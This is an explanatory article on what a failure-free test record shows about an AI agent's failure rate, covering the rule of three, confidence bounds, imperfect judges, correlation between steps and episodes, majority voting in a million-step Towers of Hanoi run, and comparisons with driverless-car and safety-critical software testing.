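# What a clean test record shows about failure rates when an AI agent's steps are correlated

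## What can be inferred from a test with no failures

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task in steps. At each step it takes an action, such as reading a file, running a command or querying a database, and uses the result to choose the next one. Developers test agents before release by running them on many tasks, and sometimes they find no failures. A clean record is evidence against a high failure rate, but a short test can easily miss a rare failure. Statisticians have a standard method for calculating which failure rates the record counts against, but it assumes that trials are independent. An agent's actions within one run share a task, a set of instructions and a history, so they may well fail or succeed together, and a clean record may then be weaker evidence than its length suggests.

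A step is one action or model call by the agent, which a judge (a person, a program or another model) marks as failed or clean. An episode is one run of the agent on a task, from a fresh start to the end. N is the number of test episodes and L is the number of steps in each. The running example has N = 200 and L = 50, for a total of 10,000 steps, all clean.

A developer might want to bound either of two quantities. The per-step failure rate, p, is the expected share of steps that fail, averaged over all episodes the agent might run. The per-episode failure probability, q, is the probability that an episode contains at least one failed step. The per-step rate matters more when each failed step does a little harm, and the per-episode probability matters more when a single failed step ruins the whole task.

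### The rule of three

Take n independent trials, each of which fails with the same probability p. One trial is clean with probability 1 − p. Because the trials are independent, the probabilities multiply, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the largest failure rate under which a clean record would still occur at least 5% of the time. It therefore solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

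Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is roughly 2.996/n. This rounds to 3/n, which is why the approximation is called the "rule of three". It always overestimates p, because −ln(1 − p) equals p + p²/2 + … and so exceeds p.

For another confidence level, one minus that level replaces 0.05, so the numerator becomes ln 10 ≈ 2.3 for 90% confidence and ln 100 ≈ 4.6 for 99%.

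| Clean trials (n) | 90% bound | 95% bound | 99% bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.9% | 13.9% | 20.6% | 15% |
| 200 | 1.14% | 1.49% | 2.28% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.023% | 0.030% | 0.046% | 0.03% |

At n = 20 the shortcut overshoots by about one percentage point, and by n = 200 the difference hardly matters. For small tests, Richard Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7) in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, which gives 13.8% at n = 20. The equation can also be solved for the test size needed to reach a target bound. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the exact formula to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text and finds that a bound below 0.1% requires 2,995 clean trials.

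The rule developed in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its origin as unknown. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, cite a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" They retell an example from the 1983 article. An established contrast agent for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. This result is compatible with a risk of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times that of the old agent.

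Regulators and surgeons have also used this calculation. Under a drug-safety guideline from the EMA, the European medicines regulator, following 100 patients for a year without a serious adverse event gives reasonable assurance that the true one-year incidence is at most 3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths. The paper called 3/n the "maximum risk", which is too strong, since a higher risk would still sometimes produce a series with no deaths. In 1997 Jovanovic and Levy reached almost the same figure, 3/(n + 1), by a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior distribution over possible rates.

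The exact formula is the zero-failure case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If a test of n independent trials produces k failures, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability 5%. A single failure in 200 trials would raise the limit from 1.49% to 2.35%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the method to bound the failure probability of control policies that a machine has learned by trial and error. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that the matching lower limit on an agent's success rate holds for tests of any size, without a large-sample approximation. The limit is slightly conservative because a count of successes can only be a whole number.

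Published upper limits for the same clean record can differ because some are one-sided and others two-sided. Many programs print a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When there are no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. Such an interval has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. For example, *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested an AI judge of agent runs, found no false alarms in 100 clean runs and gave an upper limit of 3.6%. The one-sided 95% limit for the same record is 3.0%. Either convention is sound if the tester picks it before seeing the data. The bounds here are one-sided.

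### What the 95% refers to

For 200 clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1.5%. The 95% means that over many repeated tests, the procedure will produce limits above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1.5%, a misreading that Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) call the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*. The calculation assumes a failure rate and works out how often a clean record would follow, so it does not show how probable any failure rate is, given the record.

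Suppose a company tests many agents, each on 200 independent trials, and every agent has a true failure rate of 2%. About 1.8% of the tests will have no failures. For each of these, the company announces an upper bound of 1.49%, which is always too low. The procedure still achieves its stated confidence level across all the tests, because the other 98% contain at least one failure and so produce upper bounds above 2%.

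Suppose one agent in a hundred has a failure rate of 0.1% and the rest have a rate of 2%. A good agent passes cleanly 82% of the time, but good agents are so rare that about two thirds of all clean records belong to bad ones. If half the agents are good, the bad agents' share of clean records falls to about 2%. The test and the bound are the same in both cases, and only the mix of agents differs. A probability statement about the failure rate therefore has to take that mix, or a belief about it, as an input. The statistician Bowley raised this objection when Jerzy Neyman first presented the theory of confidence intervals. He said that the user learns only that either the true value lies within the limits or something improbable has happened.

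If the true failure rate were 5%, a clean run of 200 would occur about once in 28,000 tests, so a developer who saw one could reasonably reject a rate of 5%. At a true rate of 0.5%, the same record would occur 37% of the time, so it is only weak evidence against that rate.

### What the bound assumes

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* adds that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, the failure rate is constant, failures are reliably detected, and tests are drawn from the conditions in which people will use the agent. The tester must also set the number of trials in advance. Someone who runs five batches of 200 trials on an agent with a 1.5% failure rate has a 22% chance of getting at least one clean batch, and reporting only that batch would invalidate the 5% error rate.

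The failure rate need not be the same for every task. If the trials are independent but have different failure probabilities, a clean record is no more likely than it would be with every trial at the average rate, so the bound remains valid for the average over the tasks in the test. It is not valid for each kind of task separately. If only 20 of the 200 episodes involve deleting files, for example, the clean record bounds the per-episode failure probability on those tasks at 13.9%, not 1.5%. The bound also does not cover a later version of the agent whose failure rate has changed.

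The assumption that test inputs match real ones cannot be relaxed in the same way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to AI safety benchmarks and gets an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate for a clean record on 520 prompts. Kaur points out that this places no limit on the rate in deployment without some assumption linking the test inputs to the real ones. The failures may come from a kind of input that users send every day but that the test almost never contained.

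### Failures that the judge misses

A clean record shows only that the judge detected no failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials with zero adverse events to ask first how thorough the detection methods were, and the same question applies to tests of AI agents.

Imperfect detection changes the bound in a simple way. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, express the failure rate that a judge reports as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × the true rate. TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of clean cases that it flags by mistake. Take a judge that catches 80% of failures and raises no false alarms. The rate of flagged failures is then 0.8p, a record without flags occurs with probability (1 − 0.8p)^n, and the bound becomes

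p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / 0.8, or about 3.75/n.

For 200 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1.49% to 1.86%, and for 10,000 trials it rises from 0.030% to 0.037%. Leaving out false alarms is cautious, because a judge that sometimes flags clean work would be less likely to return a record without flags.

A judge that catches 80% of failures requires only a quarter more clean episodes for the same bound, but some judges catch fewer. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) tested a check that reads only the status signals of each step. It flagged 56.8% of failed runs in one dataset and 31.0% in another. At those detection rates, 200 clean episodes would support bounds on q no tighter than 2.6% and 4.8%, respectively.

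A judge's average catch rate can also hide a type of failure that it usually misses. Mohammadi planted faults in otherwise correct runs of a simulated support desk, and an AI judge told to check every step caught 86% of them. It caught every fault of four types, including refunds without the required eligibility check, but only 18% of invented promises in the agent's final reply. For failures of that type alone, the upper bound from 200 clean episodes would be 8.3%. Planted faults need not resemble the ones an agent commits on its own, so these percentages may not carry over to other agents. But planting faults gives a tester the examples of failure needed to measure how many the judge catches, which a clean test doesn't provide.

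A judge's misses can share causes too. Suppose an episode contains three failed steps and the judge catches each with probability 0.8. If its misses are independent, it misses all three with probability 0.2³, which is less than 1%. If one blind spot covers all three, it misses them together 20% of the time. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a nearly total blind spot in the automatic gate for a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. It reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, so it could not detect a wrong item in the cart, however often that happened. Applying the rule of three to those 100 conversations would have given a bound of 3% on the rate of failures the gate was built to notice, but no bound on the rate of other failures.

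### Which number is n?

A developer can improve the judge, fix the size of the test in advance and draw tasks from real use. Making the steps independent is harder, because later steps in an episode depend on earlier ones. If all 10,000 steps in the running example count as separate trials, the bound on the per-step failure rate is 0.03%. If the fifty steps of each episode always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 200 separate trials, and the bound would be 1.5%. For most agents, the right value of n in the formula presumably lies between 200 and 10,000, depending on the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between the outcomes of two steps from the same episode.

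## The case for counting steps

An agent can fail at any step, so a long episode gives it more chances to fail than a short one. Suppose one developer runs 200 episodes of a single step each, another runs 200 episodes of fifty steps, and neither sees a failure. The second developer has watched the agent get through fifty times as many steps. Counting episodes gives both developers the same bound, 1.49%, which seems to waste most of the second developer's evidence. The alternative is to measure exposure, the opportunity to fail, in steps. On that view, the running example supports a bound of 0.03% per step.

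### Miles driven without a death

Road safety researchers measure exposure in miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash rate per million miles, because the raw count would rise as the fleet grew even if the cars were becoming safer.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as an independent trial and used the formula behind the rule of three to find that 275 million clean miles would bring the 95% bound down to the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries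 are more common, at 77 for every 100 million miles, so the same fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without one, which would take about two months.

These figures are minimums because they assume that nothing goes wrong. To estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, over 400 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) estimated that a fleet of 10,000 cars could complete the failure-free test in six weeks.

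By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel, close to the 275 million in the 2016 calculation. But Waymo's comparison with human drivers implies that its cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. The comparison shows no such crashes in three cities, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of these crashes in each.

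| City | Million miles | 95% bound, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

All three records are clean, but only the first two are strong enough to reject the human crash rate at the 95% level. Cars that crashed as often as human drivers do would have a 15% chance of a clean record over the Atlanta mileage.

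Critics of the mile-counting method mostly doubt that past miles resemble future ones. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) pointed out that every software update and every change in the roads may invalidate earlier experience. A separate worry is that the formula ignores dependence between miles. The miles of one trip share a road and the weather, much as the steps of an episode share a task. But a fatal crash normally ends the trip, so the cars drive almost all their miles before any failure on the same trip. For miles or steps accumulated this way, the calculation doesn't require independence.

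### Why the bound does not need independence

The hazard is the probability that the next step fails in an episode that has been clean so far. It can change from step to step. For example, opening a corrupted file at step 3 may raise the hazard for the rest of the episode, and a successful check may lower it. The proof below allows any such dependence and does not require knowing the hazards.

Put all the steps of the test in order, from the first step of the first episode to the last step of the last. Let h₁ be the hazard at the first step, h₂ the hazard at the second, and so on, each worked out from everything that happened earlier. Now imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and, before every step, bets everything that the step will be clean. The odds are fair. If the hazard is h, a clean step multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − h), and a failure takes all of it. At a hazard of 20%,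 for example, a clean step turns $1 into $1.25. The average outcome of a $1 bet is

(1 − h) × 1/(1 − h) + h × 0 = 1,

so on average the gambler has as much money after a step as before it. That is true at every step, whatever the earlier steps did to the hazards, so the gambler's average holding at the end of the test is still $1. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

If all n steps are clean, the gambler ends with

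M = 1 / [(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)].

M is zero after any failure. Because 1 − h is never larger than e^(−h), each clean step multiplies M by at least e^h, so after a clean test M is at least e^(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ). If the hazards sum to ln 20, or about 3, the gambler finishes with at least $20. But M is never negative and its average is 1, so it can reach 20 in at most one test in twenty. If it did so more often, those tests alone would raise the average above 1. The probability that a test is clean and its hazards sum to about 3 or more is therefore at most 5%.

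For example, an agent's hazards might depend on which of two files it opens at its first step, each with probability one half. If it opens the bad file, every later step has a hazard of 10%. Otherwise, the hazard is zero. The hazards can reach a sum of 3 only if the agent opens the bad file and takes thirty more steps. The probability of completing those steps without failing is 0.9^30, or 4.2%. Including the choice of file, the probability of a clean test with hazards summing to 3 is 2.1%, which is within the limit.

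In the running example, the developer can conclude that the hazards met during the test's 10,000 steps sum to less than 3, so they average less than 0.03% per step. A tester who draws this conclusion from every clean record will be wrong in at most 5% of tests, the same guarantee as for independent trials.

The idea is old in probability theory. In *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and the Strong Law*, Freedman (1973) showed that for dependent events, the count stays close to the sum of the probabilities computed just before each event. He also showed that a low count with a high sum is exponentially unlikely. *DéjàVu* (2026) uses the same comparison in its proofs about plurality consensus, the distributed computing problem of getting many participants to agree on the most common of their initial opinions. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) proves a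 version for the opposite case, where events happen more often than their probabilities imply, and calls the proof standard.

Ville's inequality, a stronger result, also removes the need to fix the number of steps in advance. *SCARCE* (2026) gives a short proof. If the gambler stops playing on first reaching $20, the game remains fair, so the probability of reaching $20 at any point in the test is at most 5%. A tester can therefore keep adding steps while the record is clean, stop when the budget runs out, and apply the rule of three to the steps completed. The tester still can't discard a batch that contains a failure and start again, because that failure would have left the gambler with nothing.

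### What the bound on the hazard leaves out

The bound limits the average hazard over the steps of the test, so the hazard at a single step can be much higher. Suppose each episode consists of 49 steps that read files and one that writes to a database, and only the write can go wrong. An average of 0.03% then allows a hazard of 1.5% at each write. Adding harmless steps would lower the average without making the writes any safer. Logging each step as two would double the count and halve the bound per step, but the limit of 3 on the summed hazard over the whole test would stay the same.

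A larger gap comes from steps that follow a first failure. Suppose the agent misreads its instructions in 1% of tasks and fails at all fifty steps, and never fails in the other 99%. A test of 200 episodes has a 13% chance of being clean because it includes none of the bad tasks. The hazard is 1% at the first step of each episode and zero after a clean first step, because the agent must then have understood its instructions. The hazards in a clean test therefore sum to 2 over 10,000 steps, an average of 0.02%, so the bound of 0.03% on the average hazard is correct. But the per-step failure rate p is 1%, fifty times that average. Most failed steps come after another failure in the same episode, and a clean test contains no such steps.

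In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) had language models write eight moves at a time in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. When the first move was right, GPT-5.2 stayed highly accurate on the moves that followed. The smaller o4-mini showed a weaker form of the same effect. This suggests that a failure rate measured only after correct moves would be too low for a model that has already made a mistake.

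The bound may also fail to cover kinds of episode that weren't in the test. In the example of the misread instructions, the 1% hazard at the first step is an average over all the tasks the tester might have drawn. Once the task is known, the hazard is either zero or 100%, and a clean test includes only tasks where it is zero. The proof works with either way of computing hazards, but using the hazard for each known task gives a bound for the tested tasks alone. The bound covers the bad tasks only if the tester drew the episodes at random from a pool that contains them. If the developer wrote every test task with unusually clear instructions, the bound doesn't apply to tasks with muddled instructions that users will send.

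### A million steps without an error

Some developers try to cut the links between steps by design. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt, which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier experiments, models that wrote out the whole solution by themselves did well with up to five or six disks, but their accuracy fell sharply with more.

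Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next call without the model's reasoning.

For each move, the program collected answers to the same prompt until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), since both were signs that the model had become confused. Let e be the probability that a single answer is wrong, and suppose that all wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. If the required lead is k votes, the wrong answer wins with probability

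e^k / (e^k + (1 − e)^k).

For e = 0.1% and k = 3, this is about one in a billion. Over the whole puzzle, the probability of at least one wrong move would be about 0.1%. Without voting, the same model would make roughly a thousand errors.

The system made every move correctly. By the martingale argument, this clean run puts an upper bound of about 2.9 in a million on its average hazard per move after voting. But the run is a single episode, so the upper bound it gives on q is only 95%.

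The design makes the steps nearly independent, in a limited sense. With the model and the prompts fixed, only the choice of words in each answer is random, and the program samples each answer separately. One step can influence the next only through the position it passes on. As long as every move is right, the strategy determines that position. After a wrong move, every later call would start from the wrong position, so the independence holds only while the record is clean.

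Even if steps fail independently, some can be more likely to fail than others. Meyerson and colleagues assumed the same error rate at every step in their calculations, but the run contradicted this. The first two votes should both have been wrong at no more than one or two of the million steps under that assumption. The number was much higher when the program accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones, and the stricter rules for discarding answers reduced it. In a smaller check, the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. This is encouraging, but it is still compatible with the model repeating up to a quarter of its errors, if each run contained about ten, as a rate of one in a thousand implies.

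### Errors that every copy shares

Voting works only if the copies of the model do not agree on the same wrong answer. The Hanoi run came closest to breaking this condition at step 10,241, which took 18 votes to settle. The correct move placed disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong answers that the researchers printed, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top, and moved disk 13 onto it. Two of these answers gave the same illegal move but different resulting positions. The program compared positions as well as moves, so it counted them as separate answers, which presumably helped the correct answer win.

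The condition did not hold in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two blocks of pieces along a line. Pushkin and Abbé applied the same design to it, with one call per move and voting. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but on a few, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. Extra votes make such a step worse. If 60% of answers agree on a wrong move, it wins 77% of the time when the required lead is three votes and 98% when the lead is ten. o4-mini solved 76% of runs with 11 pieces in each block, which takes 143 moves, and 16% with 12 pieces, which takes 168. The same design got through a million moves in the Hanoi run, but the models and puzzles differ, so the results are not directly comparable.

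Sampling the same model more often does not remove such errors. In competition mathematics, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that a model given the same prompt repeats its systematic mistakes whatever the random seed, and that assigning different reasoning strategies to the copies did not solve the problem. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that a large enough majority still finds the right answer if shared causes only add noise. But when a situation causes most copies to err together, the majority gets it wrong however many copies vote. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a statistical model fitted to the votes of 28 language models.

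Mixing different models may help, but the evidence is divided. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves in Checkers Jumping. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question on Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

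A shared error is most dangerous for a tester when its trigger is rare. All the calls in the Hanoi run used the same model, instructions and way of writing down positions. If the model had always read the lists from the wrong end, the run would have failed almost at once, so the clean record is overwhelming evidence against that kind of fault. It is weak evidence about a misreading that only a few positions trigger, and no evidence about inputs that never occur in the puzzle, so a million clean steps of one task can't replace testing a few hundred steps of another.

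A call that handles one step in isolation can't correct mistakes in neighbouring steps. To address this, Pushkin and Abbé had the model look ahead when the copies disagreed about a move. The model wrote out the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, and the program took a vote across the overlapping sequences. With 12 pieces in each block, o4-mini's success rate rose from 16% to 56%. The gain came from combining information from neighbouring moves, so the steps were no longer separate trials. The steps are even less separate when an agent keeps its whole history in view, because it can repair an early mistake or repeat it at every later step.

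## The case for counting episodes

Each episode normally begins with an empty history, a new task and, if the developer has set up the test well, a fresh copy of the files. Steps therefore have many more ways of influencing one another within an episode than across episodes. On this view, each episode is one trial, and the running example contains 200 trials.

An episode counts as failed if at least one of its fifty steps fails, and q is the probability that this happens. If the tester draws the episodes independently from the tasks the agent will face, the formula for independent trials gives an upper bound of 1.49% on q. The calculation makes no assumption about what happens inside an episode, so the bound is the same whether a failure sets off forty more or makes the agent more careful for the rest of the task. It does assume that episodes share no causes of failure, such as a faulty server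 that spoils a whole afternoon's runs.

Engineers who test critical software have long taken this approach. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a handbook for the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) recommend that when a program runs for one mission and its successive operations are strongly correlated, each test should be a whole mission and testers should measure the probability of failure per mission. They also explain why one failed operation makes the next more likely to fail. The first failure may corrupt the program's memory, or the overload that caused it may persist. Sensor readings also change gradually, so a program tends to stay for a while in conditions it handles badly. An agent can get stuck in similar ways, for example by writing a false conclusion into its notes and then relying on it.

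Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, accept the assumption of independence for some systems that act only when called on, provided the calls are rare and the system and its surroundings return to their starting state in between. They are more doubtful about driverless cars, which may make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change.

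### Why counting steps does not improve the bound on q

It may seem that 10,000 clean steps should give a tighter bound on q than 200 clean episodes. Suppose that the steps really are independent and all have the same failure rate p. The bound on p then solves (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, and the probability that a fifty-step episode is clean is

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05^(50/10,000) = 0.05^(1/200).

So q = 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or 1.49%, the same bound as from counting episodes. The same cancellation happens for any N and L. Even under the assumption that most favours counting steps, the developer learns nothing more about q by counting them.

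If steps are not independent, an episode failure rate compounded from the per-step rate can be very wrong. An agent that misreads its instructions in 1% of tasks and then fails at every step has a per-step failure rate of 1%. Compounding that rate over fifty steps as if they were independent gives an episode failure rate, q, of 39.5%, but the true value is 1%.

Strigini and Littlewood describe two opposite errors. Correlation between test runs makes the estimated failure rate per run too low. Correlation between runs in use makes the forecast failure rate for whole missions too high, because clustered failures spoil fewer missions than the same number of scattered ones. When both are present, the forecast may be too high or too low. Strigini and Littlewood recommend redefining the run to cover the whole stretch over which operations affect one another.

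### From the episode bound to a step bound

A developer who needs a bound on p can still get one from the episodes. Let c be the mean number of failed steps in an episode that has at least one. A fraction q of episodes fail, and each of these contributes c failed steps on average, so the average episode contains qc failed steps. It also contains pL failed steps, because it has L steps and a share p of them fail. Therefore

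p = qc / L.

A failing episode has between 1 and L failed steps, so c lies between 1 and L. With L = 50 and a bound of 1.49% on q, the bound on p depends on c as follows.

| Failed steps per failing episode (c) | 95% bound on p | Effective number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030% | 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.15% | 2,000 |
| 20 | 0.59% | 500 |
| 50 | 1.49% | 200 |

The bound on p, the failure rate per step, depends on how many steps fail in each failing episode. If one step fails, the bound is 1.49%/50, the same 0.03% that comes from counting steps. If five fail, the bound is five times as high, about 0.15%. If all 50 fail, it equals the 1.49% bound on q, the failure rate per episode.

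The last column comes from putting the rule of three into the formula. With 3/N as the bound on q, the bound on p is 3c/(NL), which is 3 divided by NL/c. The test is therefore as informative about p as NL/c independent steps would be. (Survey statisticians make a similar reduction with the design effect, which they calculate from the correlation between members of a group.)

If steps fail independently, c is just above 1, because two unrelated failures occasionally fall in the same episode. At a per-step failure rate of 0.03%, c is 1.007. Anyone who uses the step-counted bound for p is therefore assuming that an episode with one failure almost never has another.

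The developer can't check that claim with a clean test, since it contains no failing episodes. They have to estimate c from other evidence, such as the failures of an earlier version, and assume that the new agent's failures would cluster the same way. Without that evidence, the safe choice is c = L. To bring the bound on p down to 0.03%, the developer needs 200 clean episodes if c is 1, 1,000 if c is 5, and 10,000 if c is 50.

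The value of c also depends on how the judge counts failures. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file at step 10 and works without it for the remaining 40 steps. One judge might mark a single failure, and another might mark all 41 steps from the deletion onwards. Their estimates of p would differ by a factor of 41, but both would agree that the episode failed. This is a practical reason to prefer q, especially when the judge is a language model with no written rule for counting later steps.

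Because c is a mean, agents with very different failure patterns can also have the same c. A c of about 5 could describe an agent that fails five times in every bad episode, or one that fails once in eleven bad episodes out of twelve and at all fifty steps in the twelfth. The bound on p is the same for both, but the second agent would occasionally do far more damage in one task.

Whether that matters depends on the use, as Strigini and Littlewood illustrate with a spacecraft program that may fail in bursts. If each failed operation means one lost photograph, the operator wants the average failure rate, which corresponds to p. If the first failure would end the mission, only the chance of a first failure matters, which corresponds to q. If the spacecraft can coast safely through a short burst but not a long one, neither p nor q is enough, because the operator needs to know how often bursts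 begin and how long they last.

### Failures that end the episode

Some failures, such as crashes, end the episode by themselves. A developer can also add a monitor that stops the agent at its first failed step. In both cases c is 1, so the step-counted bound holds again without any assumption about correlation.

Failing episodes are now shorter than clean ones, so the rate needs a slightly different definition: the expected number of failures divided by the expected number of steps run. Each episode has at most one failure, so the expected number of failures per episode is q. The clean episodes still run for all L steps, so the expected number of steps is at least L(1 − q). The rate is therefore at most

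q / [L(1 − q)] = 1.49% / (50 × 0.985) = 0.0302%.

This is within 1% of the figure for independent steps, and it holds even if a shared cause determines at the outset which episodes will fail. Without a monitor, the agent that misreads 1% of its tasks fails at 50 of every 5,000 steps. With a monitor that stops each episode at its first failure, 100 tasks produce on average one failure in 4,951 steps, a rate of 0.02%. The hazard bound excluded the steps after a first failure, and with the monitor there are no such steps.

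The monitor reduces the number of failed steps but not the number of failed tasks, so q is still 1%. It also has to work while the agent is running, both in the test and in later use, because a judge that reads the record afterwards can't prevent any failed steps. Suppose a live monitor misses a fifth of failing episodes, and those episodes fail at all fifty steps. Then c is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50, or 10.8, and the bound on the rate rises to about 0.32%.

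Strigini and Littlewood describe a similar way of testing, in which the tester restarts the software for each run and lets it continue to its natural end or its first failure. They consider this the least problematic basis for reliability predictions, where it is practical.

### Demands and hours

Safety engineers faced a similar choice of what to count long before anyone tested AI agents. A nuclear reactor's protection system must shut the reactor down when sensor readings show danger, and then keep it safe. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) discuss one such system, whose design allowed at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The electricity company could simulate realistic sequences of sensor readings, and each whole sequence counted as one demand, however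 many readings it contained. A record of 4,603 clean demands gives a 99% upper bound of one failure per 1,000 demands, and the plan was to run 5,000.

Littlewood and Wright call independence between demands an idealisation, but a reasonable one for a reactor, because demands are likely to be far apart in time and the system probably retains no memory of earlier demands after a shutdown and restart.

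A system that controls a chemical process runs continuously, so it has no separate demands to count. According to HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, engineers usually state the probability of failure on demand for a safety system that has to act at most once a year, and a failure rate per hour for one that acts more often or continuously. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, divides them the same way. IEC's *mode of operation (SIL)* also requires that demands on a system in the first group, called low-demand, come no more than twice as often as the routine tests that check whether the system still works.

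The two units differ because the two kinds of system cause harm in different ways. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that a broken protection system is not dangerous until a demand arrives, so engineers want to know how likely it is to be broken at that moment. When a continuously operating system fails, an accident may follow directly, so they want to know how often it fails. A single system may need both measures. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of nuclear control systems that also have a protection function.

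The standard's "probability of failure on demand" is not quite the same as q, however. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that the standard defines the average of this probability as the mean unavailability of the safety function, which is roughly the share of time when the function cannot operate. Software that is always ready but sometimes responds wrongly would score zero on this measure. A developer comparing a bound on q with the standard's limits needs to allow for that difference.

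An agent that handles separate requests is like the protection system, and each of its episodes is like a demand. An agent that manages a mailbox for months is more like a controller, so its developer may have to use a failure rate per hour or per step. But many hours without a failure can still contain few independent trials.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, discuss a client with records of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. The client wants to use it where the standard allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. If the failure rate were constant and independent of the past, 30 million failure-free hours would be enough for 95% confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood reject this calculation. They think the only plausible trial is a complete run from start-up to shut-down, with everything the system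 receives in between counted as a single input. They add that even a restart may not remove all traces of the previous run. On start-up, Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared and uses the contents to help generate random numbers.

Sometimes a unit smaller than the episode is justified. Strigini and Littlewood consider a telephone switch, where each call alters the switch's records and one call may prompt another. Restarting the switch for every test call would be slow and unrealistic. Testers may instead argue that the details of one call hardly affect the next call's chance of failure, and that calls far apart in time are practically independent. Strigini and Littlewood insist that such arguments must rest on facts about the design, which testers can check by experiment or inspection. The design of the million-step Hanoi system supports such an argument, because each call receives only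 the current position and the previous move. The argument is much harder to make for an agent that rereads its whole history before every step.

### Long and short episodes

Counting episodes still uses the evidence from long ones, because the bound applies to a whole episode. A developer who runs 200 clean episodes of 500 steps gets the same bound, 1.49%, as one who runs 200 clean episodes of five steps, but it limits the probability of a failure anywhere in 500 steps rather than in five. This is the stronger result, because an episode that is clean for 500 steps is also clean for its first five.

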